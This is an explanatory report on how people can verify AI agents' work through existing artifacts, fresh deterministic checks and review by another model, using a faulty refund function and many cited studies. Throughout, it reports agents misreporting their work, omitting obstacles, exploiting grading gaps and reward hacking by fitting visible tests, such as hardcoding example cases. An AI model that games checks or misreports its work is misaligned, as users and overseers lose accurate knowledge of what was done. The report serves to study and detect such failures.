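# Verifying AI-generated work with existing artifacts, new deterministic checks and review by another AI model

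## Three kinds of evidence that AI-generated work is right

Verifying AI-generated work means checking whether it does what the person who asked for it wants. The work may be a program, a report, a data analysis or a piece of research. Much of it now comes from agents, which are AI models that carry out a task by themselves using tools such as a file editor and a command line. An agent usually says that its work is complete and correct when it hands it over. The recipient can check that claim in three ways: read the artifacts the work has already produced, run new checks that apply fixed rules, or ask another AI model to review the work. Most of the examples here come from software, because programmers were building tools to check programs long before AI wrote any.

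Take a shop that wants a function to handle refund requests. Refunds of 500 dollars or more need a manager's approval. That is the requirement, meaning what the shop wants the function to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down well. An agent writes this:

```python
def process_refund(amount, approved):
    if amount > 500 and not approved:
        return "held"
    return "paid"
```

The agent adds three tests, which check for "paid" at 100 dollars without approval, "held" at 900 dollars without approval and "paid" at 900 dollars with approval. It runs them and correctly reports that all tests pass. The function is still wrong for one amount, 500 dollars. A refund of that amount needs approval but goes out without it, because the code uses > where the rule says "or more".

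### Claims, artifacts and checks

The statement "All tests pass" is a claim. An artifact is anything the work left behind that someone can inspect, such as the changed file, the diff (a line-by-line record of the change), a log, a test report or a screenshot. A check compares an artifact, or the program's behaviour, with a standard and produces a verdict.

An agent can claim a result without any artifact to support it. In *The Evidence Gate*, the programmer Blake Crosley describes an agent that reported "all tests pass" in a session where it had never run them. It had only inferred from its own changes that they would pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between claim and evidence. A booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

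Automated checks can confuse the two as well. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that revive old software, lists 28 defects in the programs that graded the agents' work. In one case, the grader accepted a diagnostic figure that the candidate program reported about itself instead of recomputing it from the candidate's artifact.

The refund agent did none of this. Its claim is honest and its test log is genuine. But the log shows only that the function gives the expected answer for three inputs, and a busy reader will take it to mean that the function works.

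### The three tiers

The first tier, evidence at hand, consists of artifacts that exist before the checker runs anything new. For the refund function, comparing the diff with the requirement is enough to reveal the error, because "> 500" excludes exactly 500 and the requirement says "500 dollars or more". The test log gives a weaker hint, since it has three passing lines but none for 500.

The second tier is the deterministic check, which applies fixed rules, so the same input in the same environment gives the same verdict. Here, a checker could call the function with 500 dollars and no approval and check that it returns "held". The function returns "paid", so the check fails.

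Model review, the third tier, is an AI model's assessment of the work. The shop might give the requirement and the function to a second model, the model reviewer, in a fresh context, which is a new session where the reviewer sees the work but not the conversation or reasoning that produced it. The reviewer may well flag the comparison sign. It may also pass the function, or object that the code ignores currencies, which it wasn't required to handle.

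The tier depends on where the verdict comes from. Reading the agent's test log belongs to the first tier, and running the same three tests again belongs to the second, even though an AI model wrote them. It still matters that a model wrote the tests, because it chose the rules that the computer applies. Birgitta Böckeler, of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, had an agent write the whole test suite for an internal dashboard. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), she classes the suite's results as rule-based but adds that AI created the suite "in an inferential way". She also warns that such tests may confirm faulty behaviour.

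### What "deterministic" does and does not guarantee

A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same work in the same environment. A test that reads the clock or calls a remote service can pass at noon and fail at midnight because its environment has changed.

Model reviewers do not normally guarantee the same verdict each time they check the same work. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports ten runs of each of 26 prompts through a pipeline that uses AI models to detect and repair vulnerabilities. On average, about 81 percent of a prompt's runs gave its most common verdict, and only about eight of the 26 prompts got the same verdict all ten times.

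Some of this variation comes from how operators run language models rather than from the models themselves. Even if operators set a model to pick the most probable next word-piece every time, its answers will still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to batching. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. Different orders give slightly different sums, which sometimes change a word. Engineers can prevent this by using the same order for every batch size. A model reviewer made repeatable in this way would still belong in the third tier, because nobody could write down beforehand the rule it applies, and a reworded comment in the code might reverse its verdict.

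Repeatability also doesn't show that a verdict is correct. The agent's three tests will pass on the faulty refund function every time they run. Tests can reject working code just as consistently. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses tests to grade agents' repairs to real software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6 percent of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4 percent of those problems had tests that reject working solutions. Such tests are overrepresented in that sample because they are one reason models fail. A second OpenAI audit, of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

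The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had AI models write tests for programs that another AI session had built. Their test harness called every test without arguments, so any test that needed one crashed on every program, including the reference solution. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests first counted as invalid. In one set-up, the resulting gate (a check that work must pass before it can go on) blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and in 8 of 15 once those tests ran properly. The rule-based verdict was consistent but wrong, and the researchers learned of the fault because an agent refused to change its code and correctly explained that the tests themselves were crashing.

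### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and a way to tell whether the result is right. Testers call the way to tell an oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces to William Howden's work in 1978. Computers can produce inputs easily, but it is harder to find out what the program should have done with them. This difficulty is called the oracle problem.

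Barr and colleagues define the possible errors precisely. Let D be the oracle in use and G the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. Each returns true if it accepts an observed behaviour a. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning it accepts only acceptable behaviour. D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning it accepts all acceptable behaviour. In general an oracle cannot be both, and outside trivial cases nobody has G to compare it with.

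A verdict can therefore go wrong in two ways. A miss passes defective work (D is true, G is false), and a false alarm rejects sound work (D is false, G is true). The terms come from Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, which illustrates them with cases from the tester Doug Hoffman. In the example of a miss, a program takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and answers 4, and a test that checks only the number passes it. In the example of a false alarm, a printer test allows one minute for a page and fails because another computer's long document was ahead in the queue. The usual alternatives, "false positive" and "false negative", depend on which outcome one counts as positive. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) use "false negative" for correct code that a model rejected, whereas someone who runs a security scanner would use it for a vulnerability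 that the scanner failed to detect.

Kaner concludes that an oracle only helps a person decide whether a result is correct. Most oracles are partial, meaning they can rule out some wrong answers without giving the right one. For example, a person can reject 7,000,000 as the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 without calculating the product.

For the refund function, the oracle at 500 dollars is the phrase "or more" in the requirement. Suppose the agent had written a fourth test, for exactly 500 dollars, and had taken the expected answer from its own reading of the task. It would have expected "paid". Code and test would agree, but as Sion and April put it, "Consistency is not correctness". All four tests would pass, and the fourth would fail if someone later fixed the defect.

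Both versions of the story happen. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 engineering calculations, such as how a plate bends under load, that agents had completed and submitted but that then failed an independent evaluation. In 73.1 percent of them, the agent's own tests left out relevant cases, as the three refund tests leave out 500. In 28.5 percent, the code and the expected results shared an unvalidated assumption or error. For example, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the wrong reading in both its program and its tests. The program passed all of those tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks. A submission could be counted in both groups. The percentages are approximate because AI judges assigned the labels, and the first three judges disagreed on 145 of the 249 cases, which a further model then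 settled. The percentages also cover only failed submissions, so they don't show how often self-checking goes wrong.

Böckeler argues in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) that no check can establish correctness if the human never clearly specified what they wanted. If the shop had asked only for approval of "large refunds", neither a test nor a reviewer could determine whether a 500-dollar refund needed approval, and somebody at the shop would have to decide.

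### Building cost and running cost

Building a check takes time, expertise and sometimes access to production data. Each run requires computing time or model fees, plus the attention of whoever reads the result. A test that calls the refund function with an input of 500 dollars takes a minute to write and milliseconds to run. A model review of the same function takes a few sentences to set up and costs money each time it runs.

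A deterministic check can cost more than review by an AI model. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents to modernise old software, rates checks by what they cost to build. It gives a low cost rating to an AI check on whether generated documentation follows the house standard. Its most expensive documentation check is a deterministic system that continuously compares the documents with the live software and raises an alert whenever they differ. Deterministic checks can also cost more to run. Böckeler describes rule-based checks as generally faster and cheaper than AI review, yet she places a basic AI review before a change is committed and leaves mutation testing, which reruns the tests on many slightly altered copies of the program, until after integration.

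New deterministic checks are also becoming easier to build. Böckeler wanted rules about which parts of her dashboard could depend on which others, in a tool whose configuration language is hard to learn. An AI agent did nearly all the work of setting up the rules, which now run without it.

Evidence that already exists can take more effort to use than any other kind, even though nothing has to be built. The Microsoft guide opens with an agent that spent five minutes documenting one module of an old COBOL program and produced over 2,500 words. The customer's experts skimmed the first 10 to 20 lines and said the documentation looked good. A thorough reading would have taken hours.

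### Other ways to divide the checks

The division into existing artifacts, deterministic checks and model review is one of several in use, and it comes from no single author. Böckeler calls checks "sensors" and sorts them into computational ones, such as tests and type checkers, and inferential ones, such as AI code review. These two classes closely match deterministic checks and model review. She has no separate class for existing artifacts and includes logs among the computational sensors. That is reasonable for someone designing an agent's environment, where everything still has to be set up. But a person who receives finished work already has many artifacts, which differ greatly in what they can support.

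Other schemes make human judgement a separate, final category. Anthropic divides graders into code-based, model-based and human, and treats expert judgement as the standard for calibrating model-based graders. The software company GitLab recommends layers of deterministic checks, agent reasoning and "selective human judgment". This report has no separate human category because all three kinds of evidence need people to read the artifacts, supply the oracle and decide what to do about a reviewer's objection. The drawback is that this division obscures how scarce expert attention is, which schemes with a human layer make clear.

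Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, instead sorts checks by who does the checking and how binding the check is. An agent checks itself, a separate verifier checks it, or a gate stops the work until it passes. A test at 500 dollars could appear under any of the three.

Microsoft's guide names three actors (humans, AI and deterministic tools) but sorts checks mainly by six questions: what the check is, what it takes to build, who performs it, what it proves, what result it produces and what tools exist for it. A seventh question should cover what the check takes to run. The guide also overstates what deterministic checks can do when it says they tell people whether a result is actually good; OpenAI's audits found many tests that did not. The questions are still useful because answering them requires stating exactly what a check proves. For the refund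 function, the check is a call with 500 dollars and no approval. Building it takes a minute and a careful reading of the requirement, a test runner such as pytest performs it, and the result is a pass or a failure. A pass would prove only that the function holds an unapproved refund of exactly 500 dollars, so a function that held every refund would also pass.

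## Reading the evidence that already exists

An agent that finishes a task usually leaves a written report, the files it changed and a record of the commands it ran. To check the report against the files and the record, the reader splits it into claims, finds an artifact for each one, judges how much that artifact can support, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

### Splitting the report into claims

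A claim belongs on the list if it could turn out to be false. Suppose the refund agent's full report was, "I added process_refund, which holds refunds of 500 dollars or more until a manager approves them. I also added three tests. All tests pass, and the code is robust." Every claim in this report belongs on the list except "the code is robust", which nobody can check until the agent explains what it means by "robust".

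An agent that reports "all tests pass" is claiming that it ran a test command, that the command ran all the relevant tests, that none of them failed, and that the run came after the last edit to the code. The statement is misleading if any of these claims is false, so each one needs checking.

It also helps to separate what the agent did from what it says this achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to fix missing database tables by adding calls to a set-up routine. The agent reported that this ensured the tables would exist. But the routine discarded every database instruction it received because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server. Finding the new calls in the diff would have confirmed that the agent added them, but not that the tables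 existed.

### Finding an artifact for each claim

Most claims about software need one of seven artifacts:

| Artifact | What it records | A claim it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | The lines the agent added and removed | The agent changed only the refund code |
| Exit code | A number that a command returns when it ends, with zero meaning success by convention | The program compiled |
| Test log | Which tests ran and how each one ended | All tests pass |
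| Build record | What a build server did, and with which version of the code | The release built without errors |
| Session transcript | The agent's commands and their output, in order | The agent ran the tests after its last edit |
| Version history | Each saved version, with its time and its branch | The fix is in the version that customers use |
| Screenshot | What a screen looked like at one moment | The new button appears |

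The person who assigns the task can make this step easier by asking for the artifacts in advance. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) wants anyone who submits code to include the commands they ran and the output, or a screen recording if the effect is hard to show in text. He also wants an automated test that fails without the change, and he expects coding agents to prove their changes in the same way. In its guide to the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic also advises users to have the agent show its evidence instead of asserting success.

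The refund agent's tests meet Willison's condition, since all three would fail if someone removed the function. The condition ensures that the tests exercise the change, but not that they exercise enough of it, which is why Willison also tells programmers to try edge cases by hand.

### Asking what the artifact can support

Before relying on an artifact, the reader should ask who wrote it, which version of the work it describes, what it covers and whether the agent could have changed it.

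The same words can come from different sources, so it matters which one produced them. A test runner prints "3 passed" after running the tests, but the agent can also write "3 passed" in its closing message. There it is the agent's own statement, and the reader should look for the test runner's original line in the transcript.

A true record can mislead when it describes a different version of the work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it listed an older version, and the new one had not started yet. Another agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request, which is a set of changes that a project's owners review before merging it into their code. The owners had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. In both cases, comparing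 version identifiers or times would have revealed the error.

The main weakness of the refund agent's log is that it's incomplete, with no line for 500 dollars. Other records have less obvious gaps. Claude Code saves a snapshot of files before it edits them, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots don't capture changes made through shell commands, so a list of the agent's changes based on them could be incomplete.

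Finally, an agent that can write to the project folder can usually edit the tests, the test settings and any log stored there. A log on a build server that the agent can't write to is stronger evidence, though the agent's code may still influence the run. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent's attempt to repair Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent's edit used a name that the file never imported. Django's test runner calls the edited function at startup, so it crashed before reaching either of the two tests the agent had requested. The agent claimed a fix anyway. Gao records such results as unknown, because a crash before a test begins is neither a pass nor a failure of that test.

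### Marking the claims

A claim is supported if an artifact shows that it is true for the right version and under the right conditions. It is contradicted if an artifact shows that it is false, and unsupported if no artifact settles it. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the right response is to ask for more evidence or run a check. Gao's unknown results also count as unsupported.

For the refund function, the list looks like this:

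| Claim | Artifact | What the artifact shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent added process_refund | Diff | The function is there | Supported |
| The function holds unapproved refunds of 500 dollars or more | Diff | The condition is amount > 500, which leaves out 500 | Contradicted |
| The agent added three tests | Diff | Three new tests | Supported |
| The agent ran the tests after its last edit | Transcript | The test command comes after the edit | Supported |
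| All tests pass | Test log and exit code | Three passed, none failed or skipped, exit code zero | Supported |

The reader finds the defect only by checking the claim about the 500-dollar rule, because "All tests pass" holds up to every question. If the agent had written only "All tests pass", its report would have contained no false claim, and a reader who checked only the report would have accepted the function. The reader should therefore add each requirement to the list as a claim, whether or not the agent mentioned it.

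### Common misreadings

Agents and people can both misread a genuine record. A common mistake is to treat a message that a program finished as proof that it found no problems. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection ran Biome, a linter (a program that scans code for errors and poor style), and kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print that line even when it finds problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

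Tests often replace part of a system with a mock, a stand-in that gives prepared answers. A pass then shows only that the code works with the mock. Another agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested whether it started, using a mock of OpenCode's services. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the mock test passed and that start-up in OpenCode still needed to be checked.

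Exit codes can mislead when a command has several parts. With the usual settings of a Unix shell, each of these lines returns zero even if every test fails:

```
pytest; echo "finished"
pytest | tail -n 3
pytest || true
```

In the top line, the exit code comes from `echo`, which prints a word and succeeds. In the middle line, it comes from `tail`, which prints the last three lines of the test output. The bottom line replaces any failure with `true`, a command that always succeeds. These commands aren't necessarily dishonest. An agent has a good reason to keep only the last few lines of output, because output takes up space in the model's context window (the text it can work with at one time). The reader should check the whole command and the counts of passed and failed tests before trusting an exit code of zero.

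Skipped and deleted tests also leave the exit code at zero. Suppose the refund agent had written a fourth test, for exactly 500 dollars, seen it fail, and marked it to be skipped. The log would show three passes and one skip. If the agent had deleted the test instead, the log would show only the three passes. The version history would show the deletion only if someone had saved a version with the test in it. Otherwise, the transcript would be the only trace.

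Sometimes the evidence is sound but the work is in the wrong place. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to a branch in the main repository, and the pull request it was meant to update tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy of it.

A test can also pass because of something other than the behaviour it is meant to check. Gao traced a case in Django where calling `flush`, which should send waiting output on immediately, had no effect. A model's patch left `flush` unchanged and made every `write` send its output on. Django's test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again and then checks that output was sent on at some point. The two writes alone met that condition, so the patch passed while `flush` still did nothing. The patch also caused a crash with output objects that have `write` but no `flush`, which the original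 code had handled. None of this is visible in the log, but the diff shows that the model changed `write` and not `flush`.

### How often agents' reports mislead

Yang and colleagues provide the best figure for everyday work. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 reports about work. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what they established, but not merely because there was no test.

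Of the 435 reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The researchers couldn't resolve every claim, so the true share in this sample may be higher. The sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to log their work with agents, and company projects may differ.

The researchers also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Sixty-nine percent overstated what the work had achieved, while only 13 percent misreported something in the record, such as a count or the result of a check. Users notice some errors more easily than others, so the true proportions may differ. Still, given these figures, the reader's time is probably better spent checking whether a real action had its claimed effect than looking for invented test runs.

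*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure than Yang and colleagues, from tests in which coding agents built, extended or optimized other agents. The coding agent's own records contradicted claims of completion in six of the 42 final reports on newly built agents and three of the 19 on optimized agents, or about 15 percent overall. The figure is lower partly because it counts only false claims of completion. None of the reports that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records. With so few reports this is weak evidence, but it suggests that unqualified claims of success need the closest reading.

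The extended agents that the coding agents delivered also made false claims. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered one, it reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One agent was supposed to produce five categories of output for a documentation tool, but it left four empty in every hidden test case and declared its run complete.

These results also show that an accurate report does not guarantee good work. Most of the 42 reports on newly built agents passed the comparison with the records, either because they made modest claims or because the records contained nothing that contradicted them. Yet across all 50 attempts to build a new agent, the average score on hidden cases was 11.2 out of 100, and 20 attempts scored zero.

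Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, looked for cruder mismatches. He tested 14 combinations of model and agent software in six scenarios, with three runs of each scenario. In each run, the agent received a small project and a one-line instruction. He compared the agent's final message with its command log and counted the runs in which it claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations did none of them. The tasks were tiny and the samples were small, but false claims about testing seem to be much rarer than overstatement.

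Gao's experiments suggest that readers shouldn't trust the rest of a report just because its verdict is correct. He gave two models the records of 16 software checks, sometimes complete and sometimes with parts missing, and asked what the records established. The models gave a verdict in 122 of 128 cases, and every verdict was correct. But only 95 of the 128 answers also got the facts right and claimed no more than the check covered. Sixteen misstated facts, and 11 others claimed too much.

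### Obstacles that the report leaves out

A list of an agent's claims doesn't show what the agent left out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that instructions it added to its coding agent Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the safety document published with the models, which describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

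OpenAI had already run into a related problem in September, when it shelved an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it did so partly because the model failed to disclose accurately which actions it had or had not performed.

In some of Parikh's scenarios, the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Claude Code never went along without pointing out the conflict, whereas Codex went along without mentioning it in all six of its replies. The software around the model also made a difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash left the conflict unmentioned in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode.

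To find omissions, the reader has to start with the records, searching the transcript for error messages, missing files, refused permissions and commands the agent retried, then checking whether the report mentions them. Suppose the shop had told the refund agent to take the approval rule from a policy document, but the agent couldn't open the document and guessed the rule. The transcript would contain a "file not found" error shortly before the line with "> 500". A report that left out the error would contain no false statements, but a reader who knew about the error would check that line first.

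### What passing tests prove when the agent could see them

Even if the tests passed on the right version, the code may not do everything the user asked for. An agent that can read the tests can, deliberately or not, write code that does only what they check.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the two can diverge. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could see and run. In the researchers' own versions, the programs range from about 1,500 lines for a parser of JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and a second set, hidden from the agent, checks them in combination. For a database, separate visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test does all three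 in one query. The specification requires the combinations, and the researchers' own version of each program passes both sets of tests.

They subtract one pass rate from the other:

Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes, and s_test is the share of hidden tests it passes. A program that passes every visible test and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

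Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so the hidden tests distinguished good programs from bad ones much better. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under each of the three methods of organizing its repeated attempts. More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. Further rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

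The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, also grew with program length, by about 27 points for each tenfold increase. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Length explained about a fifth of the variation, so it is only a rough guide.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued the test score at the expense of the user's goal. Some of it clearly was, as when one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But the gap also includes features that work separately and fail when combined, a mistake honest programmers also make. The researchers' own programs show that the hidden tests can be passed, but not that a conscientious programmer who had passed the visible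 tests would pass them too. The test log looks the same either way, so the cause makes little difference to someone reading it.

AgentSWE shows the same pattern with far fewer visible tests. The coding agents could test their work on two example cases per task, which covered a small part of a written requirement. Eleven of the agents they built scored at least 90 out of 100 on those examples at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One had the two examples written into its code. One remedy is to withhold some tests from the coding agent.

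How reliable a pass is as evidence also depends on the model that did the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of coding tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs that broke the rules or exploited loopholes as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number reliable.

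Newer models from the same company appear to cheat less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports on tests by the startup Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploit gaps in a grading system across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tests can still miss a defect when the model doesn't cheat, as happened with the refund agent.

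### Test-passing patches that maintainers would reject

Hidden tests make a pass more convincing, but they check only some of what a project's maintainers care about. SWE-bench Verified hides its grading tests from the agent. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the benchmark's results with maintainers' judgments. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes.

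The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR used this rate to adjust the models' results for noise in human judgement. For instance, if maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's patches, the adjusted figure is 34/68, or 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would merge only about half of the patches that pass the tests.

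The maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to solve the problem, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the program would misbehave. The agents were at a disadvantage because they got a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments, but they benefited from METR's instruction to the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

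METR's maintainers had no working test tools for these old versions of the code. They knew the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and they read the diffs. The study therefore gives some idea of what an expert can add by reading the diff after the tests pass.

### What reading costs and what it can't show

Anthropic notes that reviewing evidence is faster than repeating the verification, and that it works for sessions nobody watched. Reviewing the refund list takes a few minutes, but a long session takes much longer, so Yang and colleagues recommend checking reports routinely and matching the depth of each check to the decision that depends on it. Claims that affect what someone merges, deploys or builds on deserve the most attention.

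Errors found late also take time to sort out. In 286 cases where a user challenged a report, this took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median agent time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. These times don't include the user's reading and thinking.

Software can do part of the reading. Parikh's comparison of messages with command logs uses counts and fixed lists of phrases, and the whole test, including the agent's runs, cost about two dollars per combination. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra compares each claim with the transcript, guided by the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were right. The same model caught 60 percent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. In one false alarm, the detector rejected a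 claim about a file that a standard installation command creates automatically, because nobody had checked that the file was there. A detector like this is a form of model review, so someone still has to check its alarms against the records.

Some claims can't be settled from the records. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of them, the researchers couldn't say exactly what was wrong because the surviving records didn't establish the state of the work. Code, images or details of the running system were missing, and nobody could rebuild the original environment from a transcript.

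Records also cover only what somebody ran. The reader has to work out everything else from the code, such as what the refund function does at 500 dollars. This is easy for four lines of code but impossible for the 110,000 lines of an operating system kernel. If the agent could write to the log, reading it more carefully won't prove that it is genuine, but rerunning the tests on a clean machine would show whether they pass.

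## Rebuilding, static analysis and test coverage

The cheapest new check is to run the existing tests again somewhere the agent can't write. The checker copies the saved version of the work into an empty folder, either on another machine or in a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files and software). The checker then installs only the software that the project lists, builds the program and runs the tests. For the refund function, the commands might be:

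```
git clone refunds clean-check
cd clean-check
git checkout 4f2a91c
python -m venv env
env/bin/pip install -r requirements.txt
env/bin/python -m pytest
```

The `checkout` line selects the exact version the shop intends to accept, and `requirements.txt` lists the packages the project needs. If the project had tests before the agent started, the checker should restore the original versions first, because a test the agent has weakened will also pass on a clean machine.

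### What a clean run adds to the log

A pass shows that the agent saved every file the program needs, that the list of packages is complete enough to run the tests, and that the tests pass outside the agent's workspace. The original log can't show any of this, because the agent's machine may have unsaved files or packages left over from earlier work.

Agents' projects often fail at this step. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) gave three coding agents the same 100 prompts and tried to run each of the 300 resulting projects on a freshly reset machine. Only 68.3 percent ran without changes. Python projects had the highest rate, at 89.2 percent, and Java projects the lowest, at 44 percent. Missing packages caused 10.5 percent of the failures, and most of the rest came from errors in the code, such as malformed syntax or wrong file paths. Debugging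 a failed project by hand took 15 minutes on average.

Agents can usually repair these failures easily once they see them. In a larger study, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) sent the error messages from failed runs back to the agent for up to ten rounds. Claude Code's first versions ran in 96 percent of the JavaScript tasks but only 18 percent of the Java tasks. After repairs, its code ran in all the tasks in both languages, and no combination of agent and language ended below 94 percent. Most repairs took one to three rounds.

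The rates for particular languages vary too much between studies to use for planning. All of Gemini's Python projects ran in the 2025 study, but only 32 percent ran on the first attempt in the 2026 study, which used different tasks and stricter instructions about package versions.

Many projects already have a build server that does a clean run for every proposed change. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 99,930 of these runs on agents' pull requests and found that about 75 percent succeeded. The rest include cancelled runs as well as failures.

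The checker should also confirm how many tests ran. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an audit that stopped running without producing a failure, and a report whose pass rate left out checks that returned no result. *Silent Success* (2026) collects nine broadly similar cases, including a release gate that passed on checks it had never run. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the problem. For the refund function, the checker compares the three tests in the diff with the number in the clean run's output. All three pass again, but the function still pays out 500 dollars without approval.

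### Flaky tests and differing environments

A clean run can fail even when the work is sound. A test is called flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or random numbers. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) reports that 2 to 4 percent of tests were flaky in collections that researchers labelled by running each test many times. Even a small share can make a large test suite fail regularly. If 20 of a project's 1,000 tests are flaky, and each fails independently in 1 percent of runs, the chance that at least one fails in a given run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

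The usual response is to run the failing test again. If it then passes, the test may be flaky, but it may also have found a real defect that appears only occasionally, such as two refunds updating the same account at once. Repeated passes don't settle the matter either. A test that fails with probability p will fail at least once in n independent runs with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a test fails on 1 percent of runs, ten runs will produce a failure only about 10 percent of the time, and 100 runs about 63 percent. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reports that, of 137 tests an earlier study had labelled flaky, only 62 gave mixed results on different hardware, and 61 of the others passed every time in up to 100 runs.

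Agents may write more flaky tests than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) searched test files for patterns that can make tests flaky, such as random values and direct disk access, and found an average of 0.41 per file in agents' tests and 0.30 in people's. The study doesn't report how many of the tests were actually flaky.

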